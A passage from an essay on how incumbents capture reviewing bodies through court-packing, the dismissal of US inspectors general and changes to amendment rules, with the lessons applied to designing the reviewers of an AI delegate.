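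The labour cases are less clear. Lawyers argued them days after the announcement, as *The Court-Packing Plan and the Commerce Clause* notes, so the justices knew of Roosevelt's plan when they decided them. The threat may have affected those votes, although the December vote suggests that Roberts was already changing his position.

In *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?*, Ho and Quinn (2010) analysed the justices' votes from the 1931 to 1940 terms. They found that Roberts moved suddenly and sharply to the left in the term that began in late 1936, but only temporarily. They attribute the lasting change overwhelmingly to the justices Roosevelt appointed. Seven justices left within four and a half years, according to the ABA Journal's *February 5, 1937*. The first of them retired after Congress restored full pensions for justices. Roosevelt got the court he wanted without adding a seat, because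 by July 1941 he had filled eight of the existing nine, one of them by promoting a sitting justice to chief.

Some later research suggests that threats can work. In a 2011 book, the political scientist Tom Clark found that the Supreme Court struck down fewer federal laws after members of Congress had introduced more bills to restrict it. He thinks the justices read such bills as a sign that the Court is losing public support. An incumbent might therefore gain from a packing plan even if it fails.

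### El Salvador: a court that decided who could run

In El Salvador the court's decision did affect how long the president could stay in power. The constitution barred any candidate who had been president for more than six months in the "immediately preceding" term. In September 2021 the judges whom the new Assembly had installed that May ruled that this phrase meant the term before the one in which the candidate was running. Nayib Bukele would run during his 2019–2024 term, so the term that counted was 2014–2019, when somebody else was president. On that reading the ban would not stop any first-term president from seeking a second term. The judges did require him to step aside for the last six months of his term, so he took leave in December 2023, won the election in February and began his new term in June.

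Waiting for vacancies would not have helped him, because the dismissed judges' terms ran until 2027, three years after the election. The Supreme Court has 15 judges with nine-year terms, and each Assembly normally elects five of them. The 2021 Assembly elected ten, with five replacements in May and the regular five at the end of June. In August it also passed a law that retired judges at 60 or after 30 years of service, which affected roughly a third of the country's judges. The governing party said it was removing corruption from the courts, but an age limit is a poor way to find corrupt judges, and the law let the Supreme Court keep some of the judges it covered.

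The new judges' ruling allowed Bukele one more term. To stay longer, he needed the Assembly, where his party won 54 of the 60 seats in 2024. The constitutional reform of July 2025 abolished the limits on re-election and ended his current term two years early, in 2027. The court still matters to him because any challenge to the reform has to go to the Constitutional Chamber.

### Hungary: more judges and longer terms

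Hungary's Fidesz government enlarged the country's Constitutional Court and left the sitting judges in place. Before 2010, each party in parliament had one seat on the committee that nominated judges, so a government needed some opposition support for its nominees. Fidesz gave itself a majority on that committee in 2010. The next year it increased the number of judges from 11 to 15 and lengthened their terms from nine years to twelve. By 2013, Fidesz had chosen most of the judges.

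In Hungary's ordinary courts, a lower retirement age forced out more than 200 judges in 2012. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled that November that the change was unjustified age discrimination, but by then others already held many of the senior posts. Hungary had no limit on a prime minister's terms, so these courts mattered to Viktor Orbán mainly because they ruled on his laws, including the electoral law.

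### Utah: from five justices to seven

Utah's case is harder to judge. Republican governors had appointed all five members of the state's Supreme Court, but in 2024 the court ruled against the Republican legislature in several prominent cases. According to MultiState (2026), a firm that tracks state legislation, the justices threw out a proposed constitutional amendment that would have made it easier for legislators to change or repeal voters' initiatives, sided with supporters of a 2018 initiative on redistricting, and voted four to one to temporarily block a near-total abortion ban.

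In January 2026 Utah's legislature passed SB 134, which raised the number of state Supreme Court justices from five to seven. Governor Spencer Cox, a Republican, signed it on 31 January. The bill's original text, *Appellate Court Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), set a start date of 6 May unless two-thirds of each chamber approved it. Both chambers reached that threshold, so Cox could begin filling the new seats at once. The legislature was then appealing a redistricting ruling to the same court, and Democrats called the timing suspicious.

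Casey Snider, who sponsored the bill in the state House, said that seven sets of eyes were better than five for the hardest cases. Cox said that seven justices would match other states of Utah's size. He denied any political motive, noting that Republicans had made all the recent appointments anyway, according to KPCW's *Utah governor signs bill adding justices to state Supreme Court* (2026). His choice is also limited, because a commission screens the candidates and the state Senate has to confirm them.

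The judiciary had not asked for more justices. Chief Justice Matthew Durrant told legislators that the court had "essentially no backlog" and that the lower courts needed judges more. John Pearce, who had recently retired from the court, thought more justices would slow it down because each opinion would have to take account of more comments. Arizona and Georgia both enlarged their courts in the past decade, with mixed results. Arizona's court now issues slightly more rulings a year than before, and Georgia's issues slightly fewer.

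The lack of a backlog weakens the claim that the court urgently needed help, but it doesn't refute Snider's argument about seven sets of eyes, which is about the quality of decisions. The sponsors met part of the judges' request by adding three district judges. The Utah State Bar first objected to the bill and then supported it overall, according to The Daily Universe's *Utah Legislature passes bill to expand Utah Supreme Court, district courts* (2026). The Bar still worried about the combined effect of this and other bills on judicial independence. A few weeks before SB 134, legislators had also transferred the choice of chief justice from the justices to the governor.

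Two more seats then opened when Durrant announced his retirement and Justice Diana Hagen resigned. Hagen left during a new inquiry into a misconduct allegation that an earlier inquiry had dismissed. Republican leaders had called for the new inquiry, and KUER's *Gov. Cox’s two Utah Supreme Court picks would be first-time judges* (2026) describes her as leaving under pressure from Republican lawmakers. The Senate confirmed the last two replacements almost unanimously in September, according to Gehrke's *The Republican overhaul of Utah’s Supreme Court is complete* (2026). Cox has now chosen six of the seven justices, as KPCW had expected in *Utah Gov. fills Supreme Court vacancies* (2026).

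SB 134 accounts for little of that total. Before the bill, Cox had appointed three of the five justices. With the later departures, he would have appointed four of five justices on a court of the old size, or 80%, compared with 86% now. But nobody could count on those departures in January, when the bill was set to give him five appointees out of seven.

The appointments also came too late to affect the November election, which Utah held on the map that its legislature opposed. On the same day, voters kept Justice Jill Pohlman, whom Republicans had campaigned against after the redistricting ruling. She had close to 80% of the vote in early returns (Gehrke, 2026, *Despite being targeted by conservatives, voters keep Utah Justice Jill Pohlman*). Cox had appointed her too, which shows that a governor's appointee may still rule against the governor's party.

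### How many new seats make a majority

Suppose a court has *n* members, of whom *f* favour the incumbent. The incumbent adds *s* seats and fills all of them with friends. The court then has *n* + *s* members, including *f* + *s* friends, who are a majority if

*f* + *s* > (*n* + *s*) / 2

Multiplying both sides by two and collecting the terms gives

*s* > *n* − 2*f*

To gain a majority by adding seats, the incumbent needs one more new seat than the number by which opponents outnumber friends on the court. With two friends on a court of five, the incumbent needs two new seats, for a majority of four in seven. With three friends on a court of nine, it takes four new seats, for seven in thirteen.

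Roosevelt's side lost the New York case by one vote. With four of the nine justices on his side, he needed two new seats for a majority. He asked for up to six, which would have given him a majority with only two of the nine. Hungary's four extra seats would have given the government a majority if four of the eleven existing judges were on its side.

Utah's two new seats could not have reversed the 2024 rulings by themselves. The court decided the redistricting case five to nothing, and overturning a unanimous vote of that size takes six new seats. Overturning the four-to-one abortion ruling would take four. But by January 2026 Pearce, who was in the majority in the abortion case, had left the court, and Cox had named his successor. If the new justice agreed with the legislature, the two added seats would be exactly enough to reverse that ruling. This calculation assumes that every appointee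 would side with the legislature, which Pohlman's record gives reason to doubt.

An incumbent who can also remove people has cheaper options:

| Method | Changes needed | With 3 friends among 9 | With no friends among 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add friendly members | More than *n* − 2*f* | 4 | 6 |
| Remove opponents and leave the seats empty | More than *n* − 2*f* | 4 | Impossible |
| Replace opponents with friends | More than *n*/2 − *f* | 2 | 3 |

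Replacing an opposing judge shifts the margin by two votes, because it removes one vote from one side and adds one to the other. El Salvador's Assembly needed at most three replacements for a majority, and it made five.

### How long ordinary turnover takes

Staggered terms end at different times, so only part of a body changes at a time. They slow an incumbent who can fill seats only as they fall vacant. If *r* seats fall vacant each year and *m* members make a majority, replacing a majority takes *m* / *r* years.

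| Body | Majority | Vacancies a year | Years to replace a majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court, if justices served staggered 18-year terms | 5 of 9 | 0.5 | 10 |
| El Salvador's Supreme Court under its normal rules | 8 of 15 | 1.67 | 4.8 |
| Nine-member panel with nine-year terms | 5 of 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Nine-member panel with three-year terms | 5 of 9 | 3 | 1.7 |

Some American reformers favour 18-year terms for this reason. A president could appoint two justices in each four-year term, so a two-term president could appoint four, one short of a majority.

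The time between reviews should therefore be shorter than *m* / *r*. If a company that runs an AI delegate could influence every appointment to the nine-member panel with three-year terms, it would have chosen three members after one year and six after two. The company would then have a majority before a two-yearly review, but not before a yearly one. If the incumbent starts with *f* friends who are not about to leave, this limit falls to (*m* − *f*) / *r*.

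A short interval between reviews mainly protects the first review, because an incumbent who survives it keeps filling seats. On a panel that replaces one member a year, with a review every two years, the incumbent has chosen two members by the first review, four by the second and six by the third. A designer who expects several renewals must either keep the incumbent from choosing members or limit its total time in office to less than *m* / *r*.

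Staggering also depends on a fixed number of seats. On that same panel, an incumbent who starts with no friends must wait five years for a majority. If the incumbent can add seats, the wait can end on any day before that:

| Years in office | Friends among the nine | New seats needed for a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

Each ordinary appointment an incumbent makes reduces by two the number of extra seats needed for a majority. Adding ten seats to a body of nine would look outrageous, but adding two might pass as an administrative reform. The founding rules should therefore state the number of members and their terms, and the incumbent should have no power to change either.

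### When incumbents try it and when it works

In 2023, the Czech constitutional scholars David Kosař and Katarína Šipulová compared court-packing across countries. They describe three strategies: expanding a court, emptying it and swapping its members. By their definition, the Salvadoran dismissals were court-packing even though the number of seats stayed the same.

Packing a court usually requires one party to control both the executive and the legislature. In 2020 the American law professor Marin Levy documented recent attempts in about ten states to change the size of the state supreme court. Arizona and Georgia enlarged their courts while Republicans held the governorship and the legislature. In 2004 Rebecca Bill Chavez drew a similar lesson from Argentina, where presidents dominated the courts when their own party dominated the legislature, and judges became more independent when parties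 shared power.

Argentina also provides one of the clearest examples of successful court packing. In 1990 President Carlos Menem's allies in Congress raised the number of Supreme Court justices from five to nine. Resignations opened two more seats, so Menem chose six of the nine. For most of the decade the court's majority sided with him so regularly that Argentines called it the "automatic majority".

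Venezuela's enlargement of its Supreme Tribunal had more to do with keeping the president in office. In 2004 the tribunal's judges disagreed over whether to accept disputed signatures for a vote to recall President Hugo Chávez. Observers thought the 20 judges were evenly divided between his supporters and opponents. One new seat would have been enough to give him a majority, but his allies in the legislature added twelve. The enlargement helps explain why the tribunal was so friendly to him when it later filled seats on the electoral council.

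Researchers are less sure about motive. Tom Ginsburg argued in 2003 that parties support independent courts as insurance when they expect to lose power. On that view, packing should appeal most to a party that feels secure, as in El Salvador. Gretchen Helmke's 2017 study of Latin America found that attacks on courts also result from conflicts between presidents and hostile legislatures. Both may be right, since insecure presidents have more reason to attack a court, while dominant ones are more likely to succeed.

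Roosevelt doesn't fit the pattern, because his party controlled Congress and he still lost. Conservative Democrats opposed him, and by the summer the Court had stopped blocking his laws. All these studies also miss some cases, because leaders may never propose a bill they expect to fail and may not need to pass one if the threat works. Success rates based on recorded attempts could therefore be too high or too low.

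### Enlargement as a repair

Adding seats can also undo a capture. When Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won two-thirds of Hungary's parliament in April 2026, Fidesz-led parliaments had elected every judge on the Constitutional Court. The court has 15 judges on 12-year terms, so an average of 1.25 seats fall vacant each year, and replacing a majority takes about 6.4 years. A rule against changing the court would therefore leave the previous government's judges in the majority for longer than the new parliament's four-year term.

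The main argument for enlargement is that if one party packs a court and its successors always respect the result, the party that broke the rule keeps what it gained. Adding seats is also milder than the alternatives, because the sitting judges keep their posts and salaries and can still try to persuade their new colleagues. The American legal historian Michael Klarman similarly argued in 2020 that Democrats should enlarge the US Supreme Court because its majority was helping to weaken democracy.

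Critics answer that almost every government thinks a court hostile to it has been captured. Roosevelt's supporters said they were unpacking the Court, and Nuevas Ideas said it was cleaning house. In 2021, a commission of legal experts that President Joe Biden had appointed to study Supreme Court reform reported profound disagreement about enlarging the Court and took no position.

The other party may also retaliate. Suppose a party with four friends on a court of nine adds two seats and wins a majority of six to five. When the other party takes power, it has five friends among eleven, so it also needs two more. If nobody leaves, each change of government adds two seats. A party that wants a safer margin makes the next round larger. If Roosevelt had added six friends to four, a later opponent with five of the 15 justices would have needed six more, for a court of 21. Argentina avoided such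 a spiral by shrinking its court. In 2006, under a later president, Congress voted to return the court to five seats by leaving vacancies unfilled, without dismissing anyone.

Tom Gerald Daly, who studies democratic decline, asked in 2022 when court-packing might be "good". He considers the condition of the country's democracy, whether milder reforms are available and how likely the other side is to pack the court in turn. These tests are sensible, but a government would be applying them to itself. It is easier to check whether the earlier government changed the court's membership irregularly. The evidence of that is strong for El Salvador and Hungary, but weaker for a court whose members were appointed through the regular process and whose rulings the current government dislikes.

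A reformer can also give up control of the new seats. Daniel Epps and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed in 2019 that the US Supreme Court should have five justices linked to each major party, and that these ten should have to agree unanimously on five more. Drawing the additional members by lot would also keep the government from choosing them. A government that cannot fill the seats it creates has much less to gain from claiming that the court needs repair.

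Another safeguard is to open new seats only after the next review, so that they cannot help the incumbent through it. The drawback is that a captured body gets to make one more decision. If an AI delegate's authority comes up for renewal every year, this would prolong a bad renewal by at most one year, but if reviews are ten years apart, the delay would probably be too long.

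## Who can dismiss: the removals of inspectors general

Fixed seats and long terms protect reviewers only while nobody can dismiss them early, as the dismissal of judges in El Salvador showed. The rules on dismissing US inspectors general are a good test of protection against dismissal, because Congress has written three versions since 1978 and presidents have dismissed inspectors general under each.

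### What inspectors general do

In July 2026 federal law provided for 70 inspectors general to audit and investigate their own agencies, according to *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026), by the non-partisan Congressional Research Service. The president nominates 35, including those for all the large departments, and the Senate confirms them. The other 35 are appointed by the heads of the agencies they audit. Both the president and the agency heads must by law choose inspectors general for their integrity and professional ability, without regard to political affiliation.

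Inspectors can see their agency's records, subpoena documents from outsiders and hire their own staff. If they report a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the agency head has seven days to send the report to Congress unaltered. In most cases the agency head cannot block an investigation. But inspectors can only recommend changes, not order them, as Garvey (2021) explains in *Congress's Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General*. Their influence depends on what Congress, prosecutors and voters do with the findings.

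Congress deliberately left inspectors under the general supervision of the agency head. Some members wanted inspectors to be much harder to dismiss, while others feared that a very independent inspector would become isolated from the agency and learn less about it.

### A duty to give reasons

The Inspector General Act of 1978 let the president remove an inspector general for any reason, as long as he told both houses of Congress the reason. The Justice Department argued that this requirement improperly restricted the president's power over his own officials, and the House dropped it before the Senate restored it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act* (2020). The Senate committee wrote that it expected some better reason than the wish to be rid of an inspector whose work "embarrasses the executive", but Congress did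 not put that expectation into the statute.

President Ronald Reagan removed all 15 inspectors general on his first day in office in January 1981. After members of both parties objected, he renominated five of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2025) records that no new president repeated the mass removal until 2025. For those 44 years, custom protected inspectors general during changes of government better than the law did.

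In 2008 Congress moved the notice to 30 days before a removal, so that members could object in time. According to an earlier edition of that guide, the Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2024), the House had also voted to set seven-year terms and allow removal only for specified reasons, but the final law included neither.

President Barack Obama was the first to use the new procedure. In June 2009 he told Congress that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in Gerald Walpin, the inspector general of a national service agency, and put him on leave for the 30-day notice period. Walpin sued and lost. A federal appeals court held that Obama's explanation met the "minimal statutory mandate" and suggested that the Act gave an inspector no right to keep working during the notice period, so the rule guaranteed a dismissed inspector little more than another month's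 pay.

### April and May 2020

In six weeks in the spring of 2020, President Donald Trump acted against the heads of five inspectors' offices.

| Official and department | Status | Trump's action | Reason given | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Atkinson, intelligence agencies | Confirmed | Notice of removal on 3 April, with immediate leave | Lost confidence | Thomas Monheim, a career intelligence lawyer |
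| Glenn Fine, Defense | Acting | Replaced on 7 April | None specific to Fine | Sean O'Donnell, who remained inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency |
| Christi Grimm, Health and Human Services | Acting | Nominated someone else on 1 May | None specific to Grimm | None, as she stayed |
| Mitch Behm, Transportation | Acting | Replaced on 15 May | None specific to Behm | Howard Elliott, who remained head of the department's pipeline safety agency |
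| Steven Linick, State | Confirmed | Notice of removal on 15 May, with immediate leave | Lost confidence | Stephen Akard, who remained head of another State Department office |

Garvey counts four cases, two permanent inspectors general and two acting ones, because he includes only people whom Trump removed or replaced. Lists that count five also include Grimm, who kept her job.

Atkinson's removal has the closest link to a president's hold on office. In August 2019 an intelligence official complained that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. Atkinson judged the complaint credible and urgent. When the acting director of national intelligence withheld it, Atkinson told the congressional intelligence committees that it existed. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. In his letter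 removing Atkinson two months later, Trump cited only lost confidence, but the next day he told reporters that Atkinson had done a "terrible job" in taking a false report to Congress. Incumbents rarely give such direct evidence of their motives. The removal came too late to affect the impeachment, but it could discourage other inspectors from passing on such complaints.

Linick's office was investigating whether Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had used staff for personal errands. It was also examining Pompeo's 2019 emergency declaration, which let arms sales to Saudi Arabia and other countries go ahead without the usual congressional review. Pompeo, who had asked Trump to remove Linick, denied retaliating and said Linick had performed badly. Both inquiries continued without Linick, and in April 2021 his former office reported that Pompeo and his wife had made more than 100 improper requests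 of staff.

Grimm's office had surveyed 323 hospitals in March 2020 and reported severe shortages of coronavirus tests and protective equipment. Trump called the report wrong and questioned her motives, then nominated a federal prosecutor for the permanent job, whom the Senate never confirmed. Grimm kept running the office, and two years later the Senate confirmed her as President Biden's nominee.

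House Democrats said that Behm's office at the Transportation Department had been investigating whether Secretary Elaine Chao favoured Kentucky, the state her husband, Mitch McConnell, represented in the Senate. Behm's replacement, Elliott, answered to Chao in his other job, so he was in charge of an office that was supposed to investigate his own superior and audit his own agency.

Fine's office was finishing a review of a large cloud-computing contract, including whether the White House had influenced it. But his second post was probably more important. A week earlier, his fellow inspectors had chosen him to chair the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, which was to oversee about $2 trillion in relief spending. The president had no say in choosing the chair and could not dismiss him, but the chair had to be the serving head of an inspector general's office. When Trump appointed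 O'Donnell, Fine went back to being a deputy and could no longer be chair.

Behm and Fine were easy to replace because they were acting heads. The notice rule covered the removal of an inspector general, but a separate law, the Vacancies Act, let the president choose who temporarily filled a vacant post and change that choice without giving notice or reasons. Fine had run the Defense Department's office as acting head for more than four years, under two presidents. A president who never nominates a permanent inspector general can therefore keep the office under someone he can replace at any time.

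### The reform of 2022

In May 2020 the House voted to allow removals only for listed reasons, such as malfeasance or gross mismanagement. The reform that Congress finally passed in December 2022 left that out too, and strengthened the procedure instead:

- The president must give "detailed and case-specific reasons" 30 days before a removal, and disclose any inquiry into the inspector.
- He must usually give 15 days' notice before putting an inspector on leave. He cannot do so during the 30 days before a removal unless he finds that the inspector poses a threat to employees or to the government's interests.
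- When a post falls vacant, the inspector's deputy takes over automatically. The president may choose someone else only from within the inspectors' offices, and again needs 30 days' notice.
- The acting head must tell Congress within 15 days what the office was working on at the time of the removal.

These changes directly addressed the cases of 2009 and 2020. Under the new rules, neither Elliott nor Akard could have taken over, because neither worked for an inspector general. In 2024 Biden used the procedure to remove Martin Dickman, the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board, citing a misconduct investigation. Biden gave Congress more information than the notices of 2009 and 2020 had, but Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, still thought the explanation inadequate.

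The reform still depended on presidents choosing to obey it. Congress could object to a removal but not veto it, and the law specified no consequence if a president gave no notice.

### January 2025

On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of Trump's second term, the White House personnel office sent about 17 inspectors general a two-sentence email dismissing them because of "changing priorities". Trump had given Congress no notice, and the same phrase sent to so many people could hardly be a case-specific reason for each dismissal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, a law-school record of the case, describes how agency heads then cut off the inspectors' access to their devices, networks and buildings. Mike Ware, who chaired the inspectors' council and was among those dismissed, replied that the email was not legally sufficient. His argument may have been right, but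 it did not get anyone reinstated.

The removals do not prove a single motive. Trump removed Grimm five years after her report on hospitals, but he also removed Eric Soskin, whom he had appointed as the Transportation Department's inspector general, and he left the Justice Department's inspector general in place.

Eight of the inspectors sued in February, asking Judge Ana Reyes to declare the dismissals ineffective, restore them to their jobs and award back pay. A group of senators supported them. Florida and Soskin supported the government.

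On 24 September 2025 Reyes refused to reinstate the inspectors general. An injunction requires irreparable harm, meaning harm that money cannot repair later. She reasoned that Trump could lawfully have removed them by notifying Congress and waiting 30 days, and could still do so if she reinstated them. They had therefore lost 30 days of work, which she did not consider irreparable. She wrote that the missing notice was "a statutory violation, not a structural breach" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025).

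News reports differ on how firmly Reyes ruled on the dismissals. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) says she wrote that Trump had violated the Act, while AP's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* (2025) says he "likely" had. The difference probably arises because she left open whether the Constitution lets Congress impose such a requirement on a president. If it does not, Trump had no valid duty to breach, even though he plainly did not do what the Act requires. Reyes postponed that question, along with back pay, until the Supreme Court had decided a case about the Federal Trade Commission.

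Her reasoning shows a weakness in any purely procedural rule. The inspectors were entitled to 30 days' warning, so a court that compares their dismissal with a lawful one will never find that they lost more than that warning. The rule was also meant to protect unfinished investigations and give Congress time to dissuade the president. Those losses may have been greater, but they fell mostly on Congress and the public rather than on the inspectors who sued. A notice rule delays a removal if the president follows it, but it did not delay the removals in January 2025.

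The lawsuit continues, though the jobs are no longer at stake. In July 2026 Reyes told both sides to submit requests in August for a conference on their planned motions for summary judgment, which would decide the case without a trial. The amount of any back pay could depend on how she treats the emails. If she finds that the emails had no legal effect, the inspectors can argue that they are owed salary until Trump removes them properly. If she again compares their position with a lawful removal, they may get about a month's pay.

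The Vacancies Act supports a stronger remedy for an unlawful appointment, which is to void what the appointee did. In March 2026 another judge ruled that Kari Lake had unlawfully served as acting head of the US Agency for Global Media, which runs the broadcaster Voice of America. He voided everything she had done in that role, including an attempt at mass dismissals, according to Law&Crime's *Kari Lake recycles losing Trump DOJ arguments and gets smacked down*. The Inspector General Act has no equivalent remedy for an unlawful dismissal, so the government could ignore the Act's procedure and its dismissals would still stand.

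### The Supreme Court on dismissal

A for-cause rule gives stronger protection, allowing dismissal only for stated reasons such as neglect or misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court sharply limited Congress's power to write such rules. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it held, by six votes to three, that the president could dismiss Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection and competition agency, even though a for-cause rule protected its commissioners. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld that rule.

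The majority started from the first sentence of Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive power" to one president. The FTC issues binding rules, judges cases and sues companies. The Court held that these are executive powers and that an official who uses them must answer to the president under threat of dismissal. Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on debates in the first Congress in 1789 and on recent decisions that had narrowed *Humphrey's*, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

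This rests on an argument about democratic accountability that the Court had developed in earlier cases. Voters cannot vote out a trade commissioner, so they can hold one accountable only through a president who controls what the commissioner does. A president who cannot dismiss subordinates can blame them for failures, and voters cannot easily tell whether the excuse is true. For-cause rules also protect lazy or biased officials, not just brave ones. These are serious objections to letting unelected people govern without supervision, and they would apply equally under a president whom the dismissed officials' supporters admired.

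Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution has no clause on removal apart from impeachment and that Congress has created independent agencies since 1887. She argued that the founders and early commentators disagreed about the president's power to remove officials, so judges should not claim that history settles the question. She also asked why the Court treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, differently.

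The accountability argument is stronger for officials who make policy than for those who report on it. Voters can judge a president only if they learn what the administration has done, and a president who can dismiss the investigators has some control over what voters learn. Inspectors general should still be removable, because they can be incompetent or corrupt and their subpoena powers can harm innocent people. But someone other than the person under investigation should make that decision.

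On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook stay on the Federal Reserve's board while she challenges her dismissal. Trump had accused her of committing mortgage fraud before her appointment. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the ruling as narrow. The majority thought the law probably entitled Cook to answer the accusation before losing her job. Roberts wrote that the government's reading would turn her for-cause protection into "at-will employment".

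Requiring a cause for removal gives an official little protection if an incumbent can simply announce one. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the statute mentions neither notice nor a hearing, which is a fair reading of its words. A drafter can avoid this dispute by stating who hears the accusation, what evidence they need and whether the official stays in post in the meantime.

### Whether Congress could still protect inspectors

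*Slaughter* left open whether Congress may protect inspectors general from removal. It did not decide the status of "inferior officers", who exercise significant government authority under a more senior official's supervision. In 2021 Garvey concluded that for-cause protection would probably be lawful for most inspectors general, because agency heads supervise them and they cannot make policy or give orders. He warned that the law was changing, and *Slaughter* has since made his conclusion less certain.

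Two trial judges have since ruled that Congress may still restrict the dismissal of inferior officers. In July 2026 Judge Michael Nachmanoff relied on *United States v. Perkins*, an 1886 decision about a naval cadet, in the case of Mary Comans, the former chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, 2026). He decided three claims for Comans and four for the government (*Comans v. Executive Office of the President*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026).

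In October Judge Jesse Furman ruled for Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whom the Justice Department had dismissed without giving a reason. He reinstated her retroactively, with pay from July 2025 until she took another job that December, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. The department plans to appeal (Lucas, 2026, *Judge rules that the DOJ illegally fired the daughter of former FBI*). Comey won more than the inspectors had because civil service law protected her against dismissal itself, while the inspectors had only a right to be warned.

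But *Perkins* may not help the most important inspectors. It concerned an officer whom Congress had let a department head appoint, while the president appoints the inspectors general of the large departments. Congress could let department heads appoint them instead and then restrict dismissal, but each department would choose its own reviewer. The Constitution also lets courts appoint inferior officers. A court-appointed inspector might avoid both problems, though the government would almost certainly challenge the arrangement.

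Dismissed employees also need an independent body to hear their appeals. Most federal workers must first appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, whose members the president can now dismiss at will. Baker and colleagues report that the board has declined to hear appeals from employees whom an agency can describe as inferior officers. The employer can therefore influence both the dismissal and the appeal. Comans and Comey reached a federal court only because the government had relied on the Constitution, rather than civil service law, to dismiss them.

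### Vacancies, money and output

When an inspector general's post is empty, a deputy can take over and sign reports, so the office can keep working, unlike the Federal Election Commission, which stopped when it lost its quorum. Deputies took over in most offices after January 2025. In December 2025 the Defense Department's office, under its acting head, reported that Secretary Pete Hegseth had broken department policy by sending details of planned air strikes over Signal, a private messaging app. The 2022 rule on succession may have protected such work better than the rule on notice protected the inspectors.

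Vacancies still let the president choose new inspectors. By May 2025 Trump had nominated replacements for four of the eight removed inspectors who were suing. He chose Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, for the Labor Department. Some offices have also placed political appointees in management jobs below the inspector general, a marked departure from past practice, according to the Congressional Research Service.

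An inspector general's funding is harder to protect than the job itself. The president's budget must show Congress the amount each inspector originally requested, so members can see any cut. Inspectors general of large departments have their own accounts, but those of smaller agencies usually share the agency's account, so the agency can more easily move their funds elsewhere. The inspectors' council relies mostly on contributions from inspectors' offices. In 2025 the White House budget office withheld the council's funding, which took its public library of reports and many inspectors' websites offline, according to Legis1, a political news service. The budget office restored the money that November. Because reporting is an inspector's main power, blocking publication for even a few weeks can have much the same effect as a dismissal.

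There is still little data on how the dismissals have affected inspectors' work. An early analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-partisan organisation that studies the federal workforce, found that some offices issued far fewer reports in the first half of the 2026 budget year than they had historically averaged, according to the Congressional Research Service. Staff were also being cut across the government, which was shut down for 43 days of that period, so it is hard to say how much of the drop came from the dismissals. A count of reports also can't show whether an office is publishing as many as before but avoiding the subjects most likely to anger the president.

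### Stronger rules on dismissal

Some inspectors general already have better protection than those in the large departments.

| Inspector general | Who must agree to a removal | Permitted reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Large departments | The president | Any, with 30 days' notice and case-specific reasons |
| Agencies run by a board or commission | Two-thirds of its members | Any, with the same notice |
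| US Capitol Police | Every voting member of the police board | Any, with a written explanation to Congress |
| US Postal Service | Seven of nine governors and three members of the postal regulator | Only for cause |

The postal rule is the strongest because it limits the reasons for removal and requires seven of the nine governors to agree. Any three can save the inspector by refusing to sign. Because the threshold is a fixed number, empty seats make removal harder, and if only six governors are in office, they cannot remove the inspector even if they all agree. A two-thirds rule can make removal easier when seats are empty, if it counts only sitting members. A full five-member board needs four votes, but a board reduced to two members needs only two.

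*Slaughter* has made even the postal rule less secure, because the governors' own for-cause protection may not survive. If a president can dismiss governors at will, he can replace those who refuse to remove the inspector general, although the Senate must confirm the new ones. That would take much longer than dismissing an inspector general by email, and it would be hard to hide. The emails of January 2025 went to presidential appointees, so the postal rule has not been tested in the same way.

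A high threshold for removal also protects a bad reviewer who refuses to leave. Karla Corcoran, the Postal Service's first inspector general, retired in 2003 after an inquiry by other inspectors found wasteful spending and abuse of authority in her office, but another official in her position might have stayed. A fixed term limits how long such an official can remain in office. The postal inspector general's seven-year term is renewable, however, which gives the governors some influence over an inspector general who wants another. A single non-renewable term would remove that source of influence.

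The founding rules for an AI delegate's reviewers should include a remedy for wrongful dismissal. They could prevent a dismissal from taking effect until an outside panel has confirmed the cause, and let the reviewer keep full pay and access until then. Someone other than the company that runs the system should control that access. Otherwise the company could lock the reviewers out of the records first, as the agencies did in January 2025, and leave a court to decide months later whether it had the right. The rules could also suspend the delegate's authority for as long as a reviewer is wrongly locked out, which would give the company a reason to restore access quickly.

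## Who can change the rules that protect the body

A fixed number of seats, a secure term or a random draw protects a reviewing body only as long as the rule requiring it remains in place. If the party under review can change that rule, it can remove the protection and then do what the protection prevented.

El Salvador's governing party changed the procedure for amending the constitution in 2024 and 2025. The constitution had required one Assembly to approve an amendment and the next to ratify it, which gave voters an election in between. On 29 April 2024, two days before its term ended, the outgoing Assembly approved a change to that procedure. Voters had no chance to react, because they had already elected the next Assembly in February. The new Assembly ratified the change in January 2025, and from then on three-quarters of the deputies could amend the constitution without waiting for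 the next Assembly to ratify. President Nayib Bukele's party held nine-tenths of the seats, and six months later it abolished the limits on his re-election.

Voters, legislators and judges in four US states have had similar disputes over electoral districts since 2018. In each dispute, it helps to ask who had to consent to the change, and whether the people who stood to gain from it could make it without anyone else's consent.

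### Utah: a reform that legislators could repeal

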